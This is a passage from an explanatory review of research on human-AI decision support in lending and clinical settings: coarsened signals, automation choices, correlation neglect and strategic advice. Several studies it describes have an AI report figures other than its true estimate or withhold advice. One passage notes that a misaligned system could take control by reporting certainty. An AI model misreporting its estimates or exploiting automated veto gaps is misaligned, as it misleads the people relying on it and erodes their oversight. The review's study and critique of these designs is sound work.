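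The requirement to stay alert to automation bias goes further than a right to refuse. But Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically meet them at each decision. A reviewer may have the authority to reject a command but little ability to judge it, with only a few seconds to read it and no description of its effects.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes the same complaint about US government agencies, where human review is becoming the standard safeguard. Several states, including Maryland and Texas, are building rules around review duties, inventories of AI systems and impact assessments. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets can make it rational for an official to accept whatever the system proposes. In his own research, people increasingly relied on systems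 that gave direct answers, and then missed even obvious errors. He wants agencies to test whether officials can still detect failures after repeated use, and to make sure officials can override the system in practice.

A hospital or agency could run such a test by planting known errors among real proposals and counting how many its reviewers catch, as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, along with rotating reviewers and not letting people approve work they would benefit from approving. They also warn that an employer could use the results to judge individual workers, and that any measure of oversight loses value once it becomes a target. A reviewer who learns to recognise planted errors would score well but might still miss real ones.

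## Studies that change what the AI reports to fit how people use it

People accept much wrong advice and reject some correct advice, even when the adviser has no reason to mislead them. Suppose the hospital's system has exactly the same aims as the clinician. If she used its reports perfectly, it should report everything it knows, because extra information can't hurt her when she is free to ignore it. But if she misjudges the information, she may decide worse with it than without it, and the system may then serve her better by leaving something out.

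Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) note in *Calibrated Coarsening* that most research finds training people to read an AI's reports properly ineffective unless it is very extensive, and that any gains tend not to carry over to other tasks. They propose instead to take people's habits as given and show the AI's probability in broader categories, with boundaries chosen to correct for those habits.

### A yes or no instead of a score

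Suppose a loan officer should approve any applicant who is at least 50 per cent likely to repay. The AI's score is that probability, and every score from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Her own estimate adds no information, but she trusts it too much and acts on the average of the two.

If her impression is 35 and she sees the score, she approves applicants who score 65 or more and wrongly refuses those between 50 and 65. If the AI instead reports only whether the score is above 50, a "yes" moves her to 55, because scores above 50 average 75, and she approves. A "no" moves her to 30 and she refuses. She then decides every case correctly, even though she has less information.

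This fails if her impression is too far off. If it is 20, a "yes" moves her only to 47.5, so she refuses everyone, including applicants above 80, whom she would have approved if she had seen their scores. A designer who knew her impression could move the line to 60. Scores above 60 average 80, so a "yes" would then bring her to 50, and she would make mistakes only on applicants between 50 and 60.

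Dreyfuss and Hoong prove a general version of this. If the user departs from Bayes' rule and the designer knows her impression, some two-way split always beats showing the full score. If the designer doesn't know her impression, the best cutoff for the split is approximately the score at which the AI alone would switch from refusing to approving. This holds if small shifts in the cutoff hardly change who follows the signal and if the people who follow it are typical.

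They tested the idea on 149 loan specialists in the United States with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged 50 real applications whose outcomes were known, ten under each of five conditions, and earned $0.10 for every correct decision. The AI saw everything in the application that the specialists saw.

| What the specialist saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 68% |
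| The AI's score, from 0 to 100 | 70% |
| Whether the score was above 30 | 69% |
| Whether the score was above 50 | 74% |
| Whether the score was above 70 | 67% |

Approving everyone would have been right 66 per cent of the time, and following the AI at a cut-off of 50 would have been right 82 per cent. The yes-or-no signal at 50 closed about a third of the accuracy gap between specialists who saw the score and the AI alone. It mostly helped specialists approve creditworthy applicants they would otherwise have refused. They also decided about 7 per cent faster with the signal than with the score.

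The 4-point gain over the full score is statistically significant but imprecise, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The estimate falls to 2.9 points after adjusting for which applications each specialist happened to see. The signals at 30 and 70 failed, which shows that broad categories don't help in themselves.

Specialists also differed widely in how they used the signals. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that giving each specialist whichever of the three lines works best for them would add another 2.5 points, but this is a prediction from a statistical model. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a second experiment that fits the signals to each loan officer's past decisions.

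In both the theory and the experiment, the yes-or-no signal has the greatest advantage when the human knows nothing the AI doesn't. If the loan officer has learned in an interview that the applicant is about to lose his job, which should lower his score by 20 points, she should refuse him if the AI scored him 55 and approve him if it scored him 95. She can't distinguish these cases if she sees only "above 50". Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running experiments in which people have private information.

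### Which cases to leave to the human

If the AI alone would be right 82 per cent of the time and the best-advised specialists only 74 per cent, a bank might ask why it needs the specialists to decide. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), the designer chooses case by case whether to automate the decision or leave it to a person, and how much of the AI's assessment that person sees.

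Their method is based on one curve, V(x), the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing an AI assessment of x. The AI's assessments must be calibrated, meaning that statements it rates 70 per cent likely to be true are true 70 per cent of the time. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The numbers below are made up to illustrate the method.

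| AI's assessment that a statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the assessment is right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 70% | Leave it to the person |
| 70% | 70% | 72% | Leave it to the person |
| 90% | 90% | 84% | Automate |

The designer can also use the curve to decide whether to blur the assessment. If equal numbers of 50s and 90s were pooled into one message, "70 on average", people would be right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent on average if they saw the two assessments separately. Full disclosure is best whenever the curve bends upwards like this, and blurring can help where it bends downwards.

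Agarwal and colleagues estimated the curve in an online experiment in which people judged whether statements were true. The curve bent upwards, so they predicted that full disclosure would be best for every case left to a human. They then tested five policies on people, and their accuracy predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and left the others to people, who saw the AI's assessment. Hiding the assessment from them worked about as well, because uncertain assessments add little to what people already think. Almost all the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people. When people had to decide every case, seeing the assessment helped them significantly, and a "stoplight" with only three signals worked about as well as the exact number.

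The broad categories that helped the loan specialists neither helped nor harmed the fact-checkers. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the fact-checkers, unlike the specialists, knew things the AI didn't. The specialists were also experienced professionals, while the fact-checkers were untrained online participants. Two experiments aren't enough to separate these explanations.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that people gave the AI's assessment roughly the weight it deserved but overrated their own information. A campaign to convince users that the AI is accurate would not address that mistake.

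Agarwal and colleagues' best policy removes the human veto where the AI is most certain, but those are the reports a clinician should discount most under Dworczak and Smolin's trust region. The policy suits the AI that Agarwal and colleagues studied, which was calibrated and had no aims of its own, while the trust region protects against an adviser that might be hostile. A hospital that automated confident cases without first establishing which kind of AI it had would let a misaligned system gain control simply by reporting certainty.

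As AI improves, fewer cases are worth leaving to people. Agarwal and colleagues ran their experiment with GPT-4o, then estimated what would change if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced it. The best policy would leave people a much smaller, though still substantial, share of the statements, but it would be only negligibly more accurate than full automation.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues' method assumes that a person's accuracy depends on the AI only through the probability it reports. That assumption usually fails when the person and the AI have seen the same evidence, as a clinician and a hospital system often have.

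Suppose a clinician has two equally reliable test results, which suggest treatments of 0.80 and 0.40, and she averages them to 0.60. The AI has seen only the first result and truthfully reports 0.80. If she treats that report as a third independent result, she counts the first test twice and averages the three numbers to 0.67. Over many patients, this raises her average squared error by 11 per cent. This happens even though the AI is honest and she knows exactly how reliable its report is, because she doesn't realise that she has already seen the evidence behind it.

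Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, split the effect of advice into the value of the information new to the human and a penalty for using the advice badly. Advice makes decisions worse when the penalty is larger.

How often that happens depends on the overlap, the share of the AI's information that the human already has. In the example below, the clinician has 12 equally reliable test results and has already seen three-quarters of the AI's information. The figures are average squared errors, scaled so that her error without the AI is 1.00.

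| Results the AI has | Of these, new to her | AI alone | Clinician who allows for the overlap | Clinician who counts it twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3.00 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.50 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

In the first row, the new result could have cut her error by 0.08, but counting the other three twice adds 0.11, so she does better without the advice. With 8 or 12 results, the AI helps her despite the double counting, and they do better together than either does alone. With 16, the AI has seen everything she has, and she only makes its answer worse.

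Amin and colleagues find this sequence when the overlap is intermediate. When the overlap is low, even weak advice helps, until the AI becomes good enough to do better alone. When the overlap is high, advice never helps, and the best arrangement switches directly from the clinician deciding alone to the AI deciding alone. They argue that as AI improves, automation always becomes the best arrangement eventually, unless people get better at using AI.

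A simpler remedy than withholding weak advice would be to tell the clinician what the advice is based on. The loan experiment gives some reason to think this may not be enough. Dreyfuss and Hoong told the specialists that the AI had seen the whole application, but the specialists still gave their own impressions too much weight. However, specialists who showed more correlation neglect on a separate test did not gain more or less from the AI than the others. Overconfidence in one's own judgement would produce similar decisions, so it isn't clear how much of the problem is double counting.

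### Advising only when it is likely to help

When an expert has already made a decision, advice that agrees with her doesn't change it, and she has to spend time resolving advice that contradicts it. Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang (2024, *The Value of AI Advice*) therefore design systems that give no advice when it isn't worth the effort of considering it. They compare the problem to having a second radiologist read every scan, which improves accuracy but isn't widely done in the United States because of its cost.

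Suppose an expert has chosen yes and the AI's answer is no. In cases like this the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, so switching gains 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 correct decisions on average. Giving the advice therefore adds 0.20 correct decisions on average if the expert accepts it half the time, but only 0.08 if she accepts it one time in five. If the effort of settling the disagreement is as bad for her as losing 0.10 of a correct decision, the system should advise only the more receptive expert.

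The calculation needs a model of each expert, including where she tends to be wrong, how confident she is and how readily she changes her mind. Wolczynski and colleagues train the adviser on these estimates, so that it specialises in cases where she needs help and will take it. It may then be more useful to her than a standard system even if it is less accurate overall. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for an algorithm that chooses which facts a judge or doctor should look at. The most informative fact may not be the best choice if the judge or doctor can't use it correctly.

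Wolczynski and colleagues tested their selective advisers on real data with simulated experts. The advisers either added significantly more value than the alternatives or at least avoided making the experts worse off. Advisers trained only for their own accuracy, the most common kind, caused the largest losses.

Simulated experts, however, don't infer anything from the system's silence. The user in the file-deletion game learned something from whether the assistant asked, and a real expert may similarly take silence as agreement. She would then become more confident in the cases where the system disagreed but stayed silent because it predicted she wouldn't listen.

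### Correcting for a second adviser

The reports discussed so far were true, though not always complete. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies an adviser that reports something other than its estimate because the user may also consult her own AI assistant.

In their model, the adviser has a target r for the user's final decision and can predict that the personal AI will recommend $S_P$. The user consults the personal AI with probability p. She weighs whatever recommendations she has, along with her own prior view, by how much she trusts each. The adviser's best recommendation, if her prior view already equals the target, is

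$$S_A = r + \Delta\,(r - S_P),\qquad \Delta=\Big(1+\frac1{r_A}\Big)\frac{pt}{(1-p)(1+t)^2+p}.$$

Here $r_A$ is her trust in the adviser relative to her prior view, and $t$ is her trust in the personal AI relative to those two combined. The adviser shifts its recommendation away from the personal AI's by the amount that best offsets the personal AI's influence on her.

Suppose the right treatment is 0.50, the clinician also guesses 0.50, and a popular chatbot will suggest 0.70. She trusts the hospital's system as much as her own guess, and the chatbot as much as the two combined, so $r_A$ and t are both 1. She asks the chatbot half the time, so Δ is 0.4 and the hospital's system reports 0.42.

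| The hospital system reports | Treatment if she doesn't ask the chatbot | Treatment if she does | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, its real estimate | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.0050 |
| 0.42, the corrected figure | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.0040 |

The false report reduces the average loss by a fifth, but clinicians who rely on the hospital's system alone now undertreat their patients. If every clinician asked the chatbot, the system would have to report 0.10 to bring the treatment to 0.50. The correction grows as more clinicians consult the chatbot. It is largest when clinicians trust the chatbot moderately, because correction is unnecessary when trust is very low and useless when it is very high.

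Liu and Sinchaisri tried a cruder correction in a forecasting game with 69 people. If the true figure was 100 and the personal AI's was 120, the adviser would report 80, so that someone who averaged the two and ignored her own opinion would get exactly 100. The final forecasts had a lower average error than with unadjusted advice, but some error remained. When both AI recommendations were shown, people gave about a third of the weight to their own first guess. When they had to take an extra step to get the personal AI's advice, some never tried and others tried and failed.

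Unlike the experimenters, a hospital's system often won't know the right answer. If the chatbot is right and the system is wrong, the correction cancels the benefit of a second opinion. The model also assumes that the user takes the adviser's number at face value. A clinician who learned that the system adjusts its reports would correct for it, which could lead to the cycle of exaggeration and discounting that rules out exact reporting in cheap talk.

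### How this differs from manipulation

A system that decides what people should conclude and then selects what they see to lead them there is doing what a manipulator does, and the same mathematics describes both. Dreyfuss and Hoong use the theory of persuasion, which economists developed to study how a sender can steer a receiver by controlling information. They note that their results would still apply if the sender's aims differed from the user's, although the user might then respond strategically.

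A lender that earns a fee on every loan could sway the loan officer with an impression of 35 by drawing the line at 30 instead of 50. Scores above 30 average 65, which raises her estimate to exactly 50, so she approves everyone above 30. That includes people she should refuse, who make up a fifth of all applicants. She does this even though the report "above 30" is true and she knows where the line is.

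The reply is that every report leaves something out, and giving people the full assessment isn't neutral either if they misuse it. Dreyfuss and Hoong stress that their method leaves the final decision to the human and modifies signals "without deception". Whether this reply is good enough depends on whose goal the report serves, whether users know the rule used to change it, and whether they can get the full assessment if they ask.

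Whose goal the adjustment serves matters most, because disclosing the rule protects people less than one might expect. *Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (Sinchaisri and Wang, 2026) models two managers who know local conditions and an AI assistant that knows the company's overall forecast. The managers' aims differ from the company's, and a precise forecast can tempt them to exaggerate their preferences to each other, so the company sometimes does better if the assistant blurs the forecast. Even though the managers know the rule and reason perfectly, they can end up worse off than if they had talked to each other without the assistant. In one example, the company's loss falls by 0.24 per cent and each manager's rises by 0.86 per cent. Similarly, Liu and Sinchaisri's formula is the same whether its target is the truth or an institution's own objective.

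Unlike false numbers, broad categories can still work after users learn how the AI produces them. A bank can announce that "yes" means a score above 50 and the signal still works, as it did when Dreyfuss and Hoong told their specialists the threshold and the signal's accuracy. If a hospital announced that it had reported 0.42 instead of 0.50, the correction would fail because it relies on clinicians believing the number.

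None of these studies tested how disclosing the adjustment affects the result. Dreyfuss and Hoong told everyone the rule, so they had no uninformed group for comparison. Liu and Sinchaisri compared adjusted advice with unadjusted advice, but did not vary whether people were told about the adjustment. Wolczynski and colleagues used simulated experts, who do not react to learning that advice has been adjusted.

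The specialists who saw a yes or no couldn't ask for the score, and letting them do so might undo the gain. At the end of the experiment, Dreyfuss and Hoong let participants choose the kind of help they preferred. Of the 149, 69 chose the full score, 45 a yes-or-no signal and 35 no AI at all. About half of those who had done best with a yes-or-no signal still wanted the score. A bank that offered both would respect that preference but might get the lower accuracy that came with the score. Keeping the yes or no on the screen, with the score one click away, might preserve some of the gain, but the researchers did not test this.
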